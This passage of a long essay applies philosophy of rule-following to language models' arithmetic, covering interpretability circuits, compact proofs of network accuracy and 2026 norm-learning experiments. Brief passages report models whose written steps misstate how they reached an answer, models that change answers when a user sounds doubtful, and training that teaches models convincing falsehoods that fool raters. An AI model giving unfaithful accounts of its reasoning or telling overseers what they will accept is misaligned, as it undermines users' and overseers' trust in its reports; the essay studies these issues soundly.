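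| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | None | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Number features | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

The column labels contain no method for carrying, but they made a large difference. Barman and colleagues conclude that this added structure, and not just the training sums, largely determined how the model extended what it had learned.

They also used a probe to look for the last digit of the sum in Llama-3.2-1B's activations. The probe identified the digit 12.7% of the time after ordinary training, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing, and 84.8% of the time after training with number features. But the model trained with number features got almost every sum wrong when the numbers were three or four digits longer. A model can therefore encode useful information about a sum without having a method that works at every length.

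### Formulas and written steps

To test abstraction, the researchers gave ten models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters 214 pairs of school mathematics problems. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to turn this into the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, then apply its own formula to a problem about a laboratory that makes ceramic parts. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did about equally well when they solved the second problem in each pair directly (91.6% and 90.2%), but scored 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to produce and use a formula.

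With numbers of up to 13 digits, the scores for using a formula fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula more than 85% of the time. The main difficulty was probably arithmetic with huge numbers, and the failures may have little to do with abstraction. When Qwen3-32B solved the problems with the same large values but without its formula, it scored 45.3%, almost the same as with the formula.

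The recursion test reveals more about how models reach their answers. The researchers gave models an explicit procedure for adding one column at a time and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. Even on the five-digit sums, it followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of its 90 right answers. For 55,900 + 40,560, its written steps led to 100,000, but it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Something other than the written procedure must have produced that answer, so the steps misrepresented the rule it was using, as did Claude's claim that it had carried the 1.

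### Kripke's question or a question about generalisation?

Most of these results concern generalisation, not Kripke's question. Barman and colleagues describe the collapse on longer numbers as what "the plus/quus problem predicts", but the sceptic's argument implies nothing about what answers anyone will give. A person who adds correctly all their life still conforms to countless quus-like rules, so a model with perfect scores at every length would leave the sceptic's question just as open. The researchers can count the longer sums as failures only because they had already chosen addition as the standard, a reasonable choice that they didn't discover in the models.

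The addition results do bear on idealisation. If Llama-3.2-1B repeated one reliable step in each column, with the same small chance of a slip each time, a model that scored 94.4% on numbers of up to 15 digits should score roughly 90% on 17-digit numbers. The plain version scored 0.1% on numbers of 16 and 17 digits, which is strong evidence against describing it as an adding machine that makes occasional slips. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have failed to represent the longer numbers in the first place. The models were also fairly small, and the researchers turned off Qwen3's extended reasoning in the abstraction and recursion tests, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

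Interventions could help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could look for a component that handles the carry in every column, then supply it with correctly represented digits in a column beyond the training length. If it carried correctly there, the model would have a repeatable step, and its failures would come from how it represents long numbers. If it didn't, there would be no repeatable step to idealise.

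## When does a standard of correctness belong to the system rather than to its observers?

Even a network that carried correctly in every column would be good at adding only by the standard of addition. Calling a system competent means that it meets some standard, but people can apply standards to things that have none of their own, as when someone calls a stone a good doorstop. Three wrong answers illustrate the difference:

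- *The calculator*: its faulty 7 key enters 1, so it displays 6 for 7 + 5.
- *The child*: she has 12 marbles, counts one of them twice and gets 13. Then she notices, starts again and gets 12.
- *The language model*: it answers 85 for 36 + 59. A user asks it to check, and it answers 95.

The calculator's answer of 6 is a mistake because its owner wants sums. If a shop sold it as a puzzle about working out what each key does, 6 would be correct. The child's answer of 13 seems to be a mistake by her own standard, whether or not anyone complains, because she was trying to count the marbles. The model's revision looks like the child's, but the model might have changed its answer only because the user sounded doubtful.

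### A regress on one side, no mistakes on the other

Wilfrid Sellars's *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954) and Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) argue that two obvious accounts of following a rule fail.

On one account, the child follows a rule by consulting it. Her rule might be "touch each marble once and say the next number". But she can misapply "once" or "next". If applying those words correctly means consulting further rules, she has to apply those rules correctly too, and the regress never ends. Sellars pointed out that a rule is a sentence, so a child who learned her first language by obeying its rules would already need a language to understand them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument by Paul Boghossian that a person acting on a rule has to infer what it requires in the present case, but inferring is itself a case of following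 a rule.

On the other account, following a rule means behaving regularly. The broken calculator then perfectly follows the rule "treat 7 as 1", and 6 is the right answer. Everything a system does fits some regularity, as the quus argument showed, so nothing it does could be a mistake. Brandom called this account "regularism" and the first "regulism".

Sellars took a middle position, suggesting that behaviour can occur because it belongs to a pattern, even if the individual has no rule in mind. A bee makes a particular turn because the turn is part of a dance, and natural selection explains how the dance came to shape each turn. Adults who already know a pattern shape children's behaviour to fit it. Later philosophers developed both ideas, some appealing to a community and others to a history of selection.

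### A community that corrects its members

Brandom locates standards in the way people hold one another to account. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) summarises his view: to assert something is to undertake a commitment, and other speakers keep score of who is committed to what and who is entitled to it. If the child says there are 13 marbles, she is also committed to there being 12 left if she gives one away. Her brother can ask how she knows, and if a recount gives only 12, she loses her entitlement to that claim. She can challenge his counting in the same way.

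Fenoglio argues that language models do not take part in this practice. Only people judge whether an output is correct and are accountable for it, and the output counts as a claim or a reason only if people take it up as one. On this view, the model's 85 is a mistake in the same way as the calculator's 6, and the model does not withdraw a commitment when it changes its answer to 95, because it never made one. He also regards the conventions that emerge when models interact with one another as stable patterns that become norms only if people treat them as norms.

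No test of ability could refute this, because Fenoglio's criterion concerns a system's position rather than its behaviour. Under that criterion, a system can undertake a commitment only if it is in a position where others can challenge and sanction it and where it bears the consequences. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in that position.

But people assign such positions partly on the basis of ability. Adults begin to hold a child responsible for her counting when she can respond to correction, and nobody blames a calculator, because blame wouldn't change how it behaves. A capability therefore seems relevant to taking part in the practice, though it may not be enough.

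Beckmann and Queloz also mention a weaker, social view, on which having a concept only requires being open to assessment by others. They think models plausibly meet this condition in both training and use. But a calculator also meets it when a customer returns it to the shop for giving wrong answers. To distinguish the child from the calculator, the social view has to require that a participant can also assess others.

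The most serious objection is that Sellars's and Brandom's own dilemma applies to the community, because correcting people is also behaviour. If the community's corrections are right only because they are regular, then a community in which everyone forgot to carry would be adding correctly. If they are right because they follow a further rule, the regress returns. Brandom accepts that a whole community can be mistaken and denies that norms reduce to regularities of behaviour. This avoids the dilemma but doesn't explain how standards arise from facts that don't already involve them.

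### A sense that the answer fits

Hannah Ginsborg tried to stop the regress without appealing to a community. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), she considers a child who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. After 40, the child says 42 and takes this to be the appropriate thing to say after what came before. The child may be unable to state the rule "add two", and she doesn't infer 42 from it. Her sense of what is appropriate comes before her grasp of the rule.

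This avoids the regress because the child consults nothing. It also distinguishes her from a calculator, which produces answers without taking them to be appropriate. It's harder to say whether the language model takes its outputs to be appropriate. An output such as "Sorry, I made a mistake" is weak evidence that anything in the model registered a mistake, because the model's training text contains many apologies.

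However, a child who wrongly says 43 after 40 may have just as strong a sense that the answer is appropriate. Ginsborg's account therefore needs something else to determine which answers are right, and she relies on what the person is disposed to say. But a disposition can include systematic mistakes, as Kripke objected.

### Prediction as a justification

Daniel Dennett's requirements were less demanding. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to something if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Someone playing against a chess program does better by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by studying its circuits. Similarly, we can predict most of a good model's answers to addition problems by supposing that it is trying to add.

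But this prediction fails when the model makes a mistake. When the model answers 85, either it made an error or we were wrong to describe it as adding. If nearly all its other answers are correct, predictive success can support calling 85 an error, but the standard of correctness then seems to come from the description we found most useful.

Dennett accepted much of this, and illustrated it with a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. Its owners move it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Accepting that coin was an error in the United States but is the machine's function in Panama, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought the same holds for people, with natural selection in place of the owners. On his view, the child and the calculator differ in how rich and reliable the pattern in their behaviour is, but neither has a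 standard that is completely independent of interpretation. A critic will reply that the child was wrong about the marbles whether or not anyone found it useful to describe her that way.

### Functions fixed by history

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander gave history a larger role. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping is how hearts helped earlier animals survive. A heart that stops has failed at its function even if nobody is there to judge it.

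The same idea can explain how an internal state can be wrong. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses the example of neurons in the visual system that detect edges. Natural selection favoured these neurons because their activity carried information about edges, so when they are active and there is no edge, they misrepresent what is in front of the eyes. This account avoids regularism because it doesn't equate a state's function with what the state usually does. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, since a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator, but these reactions are still errors.

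Coelho Mollo and Millière extend this account to language models. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about anything in the world, given that it may have learned only from text. They call this connection "referential grounding". Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the relevant kind of grounding but denies that they have solved the problem.

On their account, a state must carry information about something and have a history that gave it the function of carrying that information. The information can come through other people, which is how most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. Training can supply the history, because it keeps the internal states that help the model succeed. Suppose one state is active when a sum ends in 5, and training preserved it because it helped the model give right answers. If it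 becomes active for 36 + 58, which is 94, it has misrepresented the sum, whatever any observer thinks.

In a later blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a reader objects that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they behave well. People judge success in both cases, so why should the model's standard be its own? Part of the answer is that people can choose what to reward without knowing what the rewards will produce. Unlike the calculator's makers, who decided what each key was for, a model's makers don't decide what each internal state is for, and they can be wrong about it.

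### Does a training loss set a standard?

The loss function assigns a penalty to every prediction, but it measures how well the model predicts the training text, so it is not a reliable standard of correct arithmetic. Suppose the text includes a pupil's homework with the line "7 + 8 = 16". The loss on the answer is lower if the model gave a high probability to 16 than if it gave one to 15.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a standard for predicting tokens concerns only language, and find one that involves the world mainly in later training on human feedback. Workers rank the model's answers to a prompt by criteria such as truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Since the truth of an answer depends on the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this training can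 give the model the function of producing true statements.

Training rewards answers that human raters are expected to rank highly. As long as the raters judge correctly, the model's training history fits "say what is true" and "say what the raters will accept" equally well. But raters can be fooled. When they prefer a convincing falsehood, the two standards require different answers, and the model learns to give the false one.

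The image models that recognised fish partly by the fishermen's fingers raise the same problem. Looking for fingers helped in the training photographs, but suppose such a model fails to recognise a fish in a picture with no hands. By the makers' standard it has made a mistake. Functional theories give different results. Millikan asks which condition made the internal state useful, and the answer is that a fish was present, so the state has failed. Neander's approach concentrates on what training selected the state to respond to. If that was fingers, it has done its job, and the job was a bad way to recognise fish. (Philosophers have long had the same argument about frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small, dark moving things.)

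The loss therefore supplies a standard for the model only in a limited sense. It helps explain why the model has the internal states it has, and the makers can be wrong about what those states are for. But the loss is not part of the network. No one has to calculate it when the trained model answers a question, and the model may contain nothing that compares its answers with what the loss would have favoured. When the loss and the intended task differ, a high score on the task shows that the model meets the makers' standard, but training may have given its internal states a different one. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggest that models may represent the world in "alien" ways because their conditions for success are alien.

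They also think a prompt can set a temporary standard. If a user gives the examples 60 + 70 = 30 and 80 + 50 = 30, the right answer to 90 + 20 in that conversation is probably 10, because both examples fit addition modulo 100. The model's weights don't change, and the standard disappears when the conversation ends.

### Can models tell a norm from a habit?

Two sets of experiments in 2026 tested whether models can learn which behaviour a community enforces. Both used arbitrary rules so that models couldn't recall them from training.

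*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a model in a simulated café, shop or similar setting with 5 to 9 other agents. The model had to complete two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, under one of 50 hidden rules. A rule might forbid an area, require agents to move in a certain rhythm, or say who can take which seat. Agents could always break the rule, but any that did got a red X that everyone could see. The model had 200 steps to work out the rule, and then took new tests using only its final written description of the rule. In every test, the shortest route to the goals would break the rule.

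The table gives the percentage of tests in which the newcomer completed both goals without breaking the rule:

| Newcomer | Same layout as in learning | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human on each rule | 88.0 | 88.0 |

The human figure shows that the task is possible, but it isn't an average, and it covers only 25 of the rules. The models' main difficulty was discovering the rule, since GPT-5.6 Sol usually obeyed it when told. Models improved their descriptions most after breaking the rule themselves, less after seeing others penalised, and hardly at all after seeing others behave acceptably. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 unpenalised moves that contradicted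 this belief, but revised it only after it was penalised itself.

To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol was merely copying the other agents, Li and colleagues took eight rules it had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model kept a perfect score on six of the eight rules and never treated the habit as the rule.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found much more copying. The newcomer, a small model (Gemma-3 4B), answered difficult exam questions and could improve its answers by debating with two other models. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", and otherwise replied "No response." A newcomer that could only look back over recent debates rarely learned the rule, even when the researchers used a more powerful Claude model. Performance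 improved when they added a separate component to work out the rule or edit the newcomer's answers to fit it.

The researchers then gave the other models personal quirks that had no effect on access to the debate. The better the newcomer followed the real rule, the more quirks it copied. One component was supposed to learn that answers must include a certain symbol, but its description of the rule also required the word "side", the invented word "velmish" and a second symbol. Components that compared accepted answers with rejected ones copied the quirks somewhat less.

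Copying harmless quirks might be a sensible precaution, so Wynn and colleagues tested quirks that interfered with answering. They limited answers to 200 words and introduced quirks such as writing a sonnet first, which left less room for the answer. Children also copy pointless actions, but fewer when copying has a downside. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used for the extra component, both accuracy on the questions and rule-following fell by more than 50%. The word limit might have lowered the scores in other ways, but the drop was especially large where copying had been most common before.

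The two results don't directly contradict each other, because NormGym marks the penalised move immediately, while a refusal to debate doesn't indicate what was wrong with an answer. NormGym's favourable result also comes from one strong model on eight rules it had already mastered. Together, the experiments suggest that some models can tell a norm from a habit when penalties are clear, but that copying can look like grasping a norm when penalties are unclear.

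Neither experiment tests whether the norm becomes the model's own. A newcomer could avoid penalties the way a pedestrian avoids ice, without treating anything as wrong. On Brandom's view, a newcomer that had made the norm its own should also be able to hold others to it, but in NormGym it can only move or wait. Li and colleagues trained a small model to judge other agents' moves as well as choose its own. This raised its success on new rules from 0% to 13.7%, more than training on either skill alone, but it still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

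### What an internal error signal could show

Interpretability could help distinguish a model that corrects a mistake from one that changes its answer because the user doubts it. Researchers could look for an internal state that differs between right and wrong sums before the model revises them. If blocking this state stopped the model from correcting wrong sums, and adding it made the model revise right ones, the state would help cause the corrections. The state should also depend on the answer and not on the question "Are you sure?", since a user can ask that after any sum.

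Claude 3.5 Haiku's parallel mechanisms suggest how such a signal could work. If the model answers 85 for 36 + 59 but its rough estimate is 92, the gap could trigger a second attempt. The signal might even respond to wrong answers that the model couldn't correct. The model would then be applying a standard that its own performance failed to meet, which is impossible under regularism.

The same method could improve the experiments on norms. Researchers could look for where a newcomer records which behaviour led to a penalty, then change that record. A model that had learned what the community enforces should switch from the old rule to the new one, while a model that was only copying should carry on as before.

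An error signal would still not guarantee that the standard is the right one. Kripke's Smith, who never carries, could check her answer of 28 for 19 + 19 in the same way and be satisfied with it. If a model had a signal like hers, researchers could discover that its standard is addition without carrying, but they would need another standard to call this a mistake. Experiments on the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet have a similar limit. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, when researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described the bridge as its own physical form. The intervention shows that the feature affects what the model says about the bridge, but the description is an error only because of some further fact about what the feature is for or how people use the words.

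Some of those further facts lie outside the network. Suppose a random number generator produced exactly the same weights as a trained model. Every intervention would have the same effect on both, but on the functional view only the trained model's states would have functions. Some philosophers consider this a good reason to reject historical theories, since the two models would succeed and fail in the same cases. Someone who accepts such a theory has to study how the model was trained as well as how it works. On Brandom's view, that would not be enough, because the model's standing also depends on how it and others treat each other's claims.

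A system can have an error signal without having a standard of its own in the way the child does. Some computer memory stores extra bits that let it detect and correct a corrupted bit automatically, but engineers chose both the standard it applies and the way it checks. The child can also discover that her way of checking is wrong, for example when her brother points out that she keeps skipping the marble under the chair. A model that could use this kind of evidence to change how it checks its sums, and not just to correct a single answer, would be closer to the child than to the memory chip.

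## What would a non-circular explanation of learned competence require?

Even if everyone accepts addition as the standard, so that 95 is the right answer to 36 + 59, researchers still have to explain why a trained network so often gives right answers. Their explanation can be circular in at least three ways. They can name the ability as part of its own explanation, use the same evidence to choose a circuit and to confirm it, or use the right answers to decide which components belong to the circuit.

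### Three ways to go in a circle

"The model adds because it contains an addition circuit" explains the ability only by naming it. A more detailed account can do the same in one of its steps. Chughtai and colleagues studied networks that combined rearrangements of five books. Their account includes a step that multiplies two matrices, which is the same operation as combining the rearrangements, written in a different notation. Wu and colleagues point out that this account treats the neurons that supposedly do the multiplying as a black box. Until someone explains how those neurons multiply, the account of how the network combines rearrangements still includes an unexplained step that does the combining.

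An explanation can also be circular because researchers count the same evidence twice. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes three common criteria for a circuit. It should behave like the whole model (faithfulness), keep doing so when researchers remove the same components from both (completeness), and contain nothing it doesn't need (minimality). Some algorithms search for circuits that roughly meet all three. Suppose a search uses 1,000 sums and returns a circuit that gives the model's answer to 950 of them. The search selected the circuit because of those matches, so they are weak evidence that the model adds this way. New sums or interventions that weren't used in the search would be a better test.

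The last circularity comes from how researchers choose a circuit's components. They often rate a component by how much it raises the model's score for the right answer. Suppose a model answers 85 for 36 + 59 because the component that raises 85 outweighs the one that raises 95. Researchers who use this rating will keep the component that raises 95 and drop the other, so their circuit will add more accurately than the model does. Nikankin and colleagues traced their arithmetic circuit on problems that the model got right. That is a sensible way to study successes, but such a circuit can't show why the model succeeds only as often as it does. To explain that, researchers have to measure each component's effect on whatever answer the model gives, right or wrong.

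Wu and colleagues guard against an extreme version of this mistake when they turn an account of a network into a guaranteed minimum accuracy. They require the guarantee to be true even if the account is false. Otherwise someone could supply the claim that the network is 100% accurate as the "account", and their program would return 100% as the guaranteed minimum.

### Four requirements

An explanation that avoids these circles, and that also covers the fact that the ability is learned, would have to meet four requirements. The list is a synthesis of the arguments of philosophers and interpretability researchers, and isn't an established test:

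- *Independent description*: researchers can describe each part without mentioning the ability they want to explain. In a network that finds the largest of several numbers, "this head copies the number it attends to" passes, and "this head finds the largest number" fails.
- *Derivation*: it follows from the description how often the network succeeds.
- *Prediction*: the description implies successes and failures that researchers had not yet observed when they wrote it.
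- *Origin*: facts about training imply that parts like these would form.

A network wired by hand could meet the first three requirements, with its designer's plan taking the place of training. The requirement to explain where the competence came from follows from the word "learned" in the question.

Derivation also depends on a standard of correctness, because nobody can count successes without one. The requirement assumes this standard without settling whose it is.

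### Proving how well a network does

Compact proofs are the most exact way to meet the derivation requirement. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced them in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs right.

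Each network had one attention head and no separate layer of neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, and it copies what it attends to into the output. For 12, 50, 49 and 3, about 77% of the attention goes to 50 and almost all the rest to 49, so the network outputs 50. The input 50, 49, 49, 49 is harder because the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention and the three 49s together get the rest.

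This description implies that the network will usually find the largest number, even though it includes no step defined as finding it. The description also suggests where the network might fail. Copying works reliably only for numbers from about 7 upwards, so the network might give a wrong answer when every number in the input is smaller. There are only 2,401 such inputs, but an average network makes about 13,000 mistakes, so most of the mistakes must have another cause.

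To prove how accurate a network is, researchers could run it on every input. This gives the exact figure, but the proof is as long as it could be and requires no understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues used what they knew about the mechanism to check fewer cases. Wherever they didn't understand something, they assumed it lowered accuracy as much as possible.

One of their proofs uses the fact that the network's output is close to a weighted average of what it copies from the four positions. To cover the input 12, 50, 49, 3, the proof checks simpler inputs made from the same numbers, such as 12, 50, 12, 3 and 49, 50, 49, 3, which contain at most three different numbers. If the network gets all the simpler inputs right, it must get the original right too, because an average can't be worse than the worst value in it. The number of cases scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴, so Gross and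 colleagues call this the cubic proof.

A shorter kind of proof uses the fact that attention rises steadily with a number's size to group together all the numbers well below the largest, so it doesn't even have to check every combination of three numbers. The table gives averages for the 151 networks. The last column shows how many quantities researchers would still have to measure to describe a network's behaviour fully, after accepting the proof's assumptions about the network's structure.

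| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% | About 1 billion |
| Cubic | About 34 million | 95.3% | About 16,000 |
| Shorter than cubic | About 2 million | 70.2% | About 8,000 |

The cubic proof needs roughly four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the guaranteed accuracy falls by less than five percentage points. This is strong evidence that the description captures most of what the networks do. Shorter proofs give much weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, and some of the most simplified guaranteed only about 28% accuracy.

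A low guarantee can come from a clumsy proof as well as from a poor understanding of the network. The 70.2% in the table depends on a trick for adding up quantities that vary by different amounts. Without it, a proof of about the same length guaranteed only 34.9%. But the guarantee also depends partly on how well the description fits the network. Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as if it depended only on a number's size, and among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be higher for networks where this was closer to true.

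### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to longer and harder cases is what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". A network's weights always contain noise that doesn't fit the researchers' description. In these networks, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 600 times stronger in the product than the next strongest pattern, so researchers lose little by ignoring everything else. But if they simplify each of the four matrices separately and assume the errors combine in the worst possible way, the guarantee becomes worthless.

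Suppose four quantities might each be 10% too large. Unless researchers can prove that some of the errors cancel, they have to allow for the product being 46% too large. To prove it, they must either know something about how the errors are related or do the full multiplication that the proof was meant to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't build up from one layer to the next. If they are right, an accurate description might not lead to a useful proof.

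Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with their account of modular addition, in which a layer of neurons adds up thin rectangles under a curve. In the network they studied most closely, the layer's actual error was between 3% and 5%, but from the weights they could prove only an upper bound of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. This bound is still informative, because a useless one would be 100% or more. They knew that regions with too many rectangles partly offset regions with too few, but they could not calculate this effect with little computation.

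Researchers also used to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a general procedure for producing them. It starts from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but rebuilds a model's activations at many layers from a single list of features. The proof's error grows when several features affect the same neuron. In an ordinary crosscoder for a small story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied on average about 30% of the total feature contribution to a neuron. A training penalty on the weaker features raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the rebuilt activations.

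The penalty made the model's computation easier to summarise. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer, a crosscoder with the penalty retained 63% of the performance it recovered with its full list of features, while an ordinary crosscoder retained 10%. The procedure gives meaningful limits within a single layer of neurons, but not yet for a whole model, even one this small.

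Other researchers make guarantees easier to establish by claiming less. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) limits each claim to a set of inputs declared in advance. A solver, a program that searches for logical counterexamples, checks whether a short symbolic description matches a circuit on every input in that set. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend claims about attention from a single input to every input within a limited distance of it. Both methods can confirm a description of part of a model, but an explanation of the whole ability must still connect those parts to the model's success.

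### Which explanation is better?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a broader way to compare explanations. They draw on four traditions in the philosophy of science to collect "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most when choosing between explanations.

Fruitfulness is how well an explanation fits data that researchers didn't have when they proposed it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with accuracy, which is how well the explanation fits the data the researchers already had. They compare fruitfulness to a model's score on test data and accuracy to its score on training data. The circuit with 950 matches is accurate, but nobody yet knows whether it is fruitful.

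An explanation is easy to vary if its supporters can adjust it to fit any result. Suppose a proposed circuit fails on 27 + 35 and a researcher adds "plus one neuron that handles 27 + 35". The explanation now fits the data better, but it is longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by subtracting its complexity from the log probability it assigns to the data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would raise its score. They warn that sparse autoencoders can be too easy to adjust, because researchers can keep adding features, and some features have little effect on what the model does.

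Another of their virtues, co-explanation, is the degree to which an explanation connects observations. In a pizza network with a single circle, the difficulty of a sum depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so 60 + 3 and 61 + 4 are equally hard. Suppose two explanations both give each sum a 50% chance of failing. The first treats the failures as independent, so it gives a 25% chance that both sums fail. The second implies that the sums fail together, so it gives a 50% chance. If both sums do fail, the second explanation assigned twice the probability to that result, although the two explanations predict either sum alone equally well.

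Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that most work on circuits neglects co-explanation and general laws, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved or interact. They rate compact proofs highly because these reward both accuracy and simplicity. But a compact proof only evaluates an explanation, and researchers have to find the explanation some other way.

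The virtues help to rank two explanations of addition, but we still need the four requirements to help show what both leave out. Fruitfulness is the virtue closest to the prediction requirement, and it can be useful even when a prediction fails. The pizza formula implies that a network's scores should shrink when its two inputs are nearly opposite on a circle. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula fitted the scores of their supposed pizza network better, accounting for 98% of the variation compared with 86% for the pizza formula.

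They traced the mismatch to a second, weaker wave in most of the neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave supports the right answer most strongly where the pizza's own signal nearly disappears. The original account left out this wave, and researchers could discover the omission because the account was specific enough to be tested and shown wrong.

### Why "it was trained to add" explains so little

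Training a network to add means repeatedly changing its weights so that correct sums get higher scores. So "it adds because it was trained to add" means that a process favouring correct sums produced a network that gives them. Like the dormitive virtue, this explanation narrows the search somewhat, since it rules out luck and hand-written rules. But it is equally true of a network that uses the clock algorithm and one that uses the pizza algorithm. It was also true of Nanda and colleagues' network during the thousands of passes through the training data when the network still failed on new pairs.

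An explanation of how a competence arose has to identify something that could have been different, such as the training data, the starting weights or the penalty on large weights (weight decay), and show how it led to the parts that researchers found. For example, Nanda and colleagues' networks needed weight decay or some similar pressure to grok, meaning to generalize long after fitting the training data.

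Some theorists have gone further and derived a network's structure from the kinds of solution that training favours. They mainly use the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. With only the frequencies 1 and 50, the right answer to 60 + 70 modulo 113 scored 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scored 1.871, a margin of 0.129. Making all the weights larger can widen the margin, so theorists ask which network has the widest margin for weights of a given total size. A penalty on large weights tends to push training towards such networks.

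According to Wu and colleagues, Morwani and colleagues (2024) answered this question for networks that combine the members of a group, a task that includes modular addition. They studied networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. They proved that such a network with the widest possible margin must have the structure that Chughtai and colleagues had observed, in which each neuron's weights come from a single set of matrices. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations. We should therefore expect the waves if training gets as much margin as it can from small weights.

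This comes much closer to an explanation of origin than "it was trained to combine rearrangements", but it describes the best possible network, which training may not produce. Wu and colleagues found a group of networks that solved the task but departed from their account. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. A theory of the best solution can't explain why training settled on a worse one.

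Wu and colleagues found a preference for matrices whose circuits need the fewest neurons. This pattern has not yet been derived, but it links the parts to a quantity that training might reduce, the number of neurons. A stronger result would trace the training process itself. Gross and colleagues cite a proof of this kind by Nichani and colleagues, who showed that gradient descent, the standard training method, creates induction heads in a greatly simplified two-layer transformer. The theory by He and colleagues of how starting weights determine a network's frequencies is another step in this direction.

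More recent proofs about modular addition often address related questions. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) includes margin bounds that do not depend on how many neurons a network has. Such bounds can help explain why a network that fits its training sums with a wide margin also succeeds on new ones, but not why it contains one structure instead of another. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that certain idealised networks, with neurons built from cosine or square waves, are almost certain to reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit. The proof derives the networks' success from their parts, but does not explain how training produces those parts.

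*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes the most ambitious proposal, a "learning mechanics" that would start from the equations of training and predict a network's internal representations, final weights and performance. The evidence it cites includes simple cases that theorists can solve exactly, mathematical limits such as infinitely wide networks, and regularities that recur in very different models. Researchers also know the exact rule that changes the weights and can record every step, an advantage that most sciences lack.

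Such a theory might still explain little about a particular circuit. It would mostly describe broad averages, and its supporters expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. The modular addition network is both small and artificial, so the general theory may not cover the ability that researchers can best explain by its parts. For large models, researchers could instead have good theories of how training usually goes but no detailed account of the parts.

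### Is a large model too complicated to explain?

The requirement of a derivation may be impossible to meet for large models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, makes part of this case in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. A proof has to allow for every way a network's parts might interact, including ways that don't matter in practice. ARC therefore considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal.

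It is hard to prove a lack of structure. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no sign of any pattern that would make the proportion different. Similarly, a researcher who sees that one curve detector feeds another can't guarantee what the second will do without showing that no other neuron cancels the signal.

Some abilities may have no short explanation. Knowing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris doesn't help you work out where the Space Needle is, so a model that recalls a million unrelated facts may have to store them more or less one by one. A full explanation of its recall would then be about as long as the list of facts.

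ARC responds to the first problem by replacing proofs with "heuristic explanations", which assume that there is no further structure until someone points it out. For example, we would estimate that a tenth of π's digits are zeros, and revise that estimate if someone found a pattern. Gabriel Wu applied the idea to one of the networks that find the largest of four numbers. His estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the guarantees from the proofs. An estimate like this is a reasonable form of derivation for explaining why a network usually succeeds. It is less useful for ruling out rare failures, because the overlooked structure might cause them.

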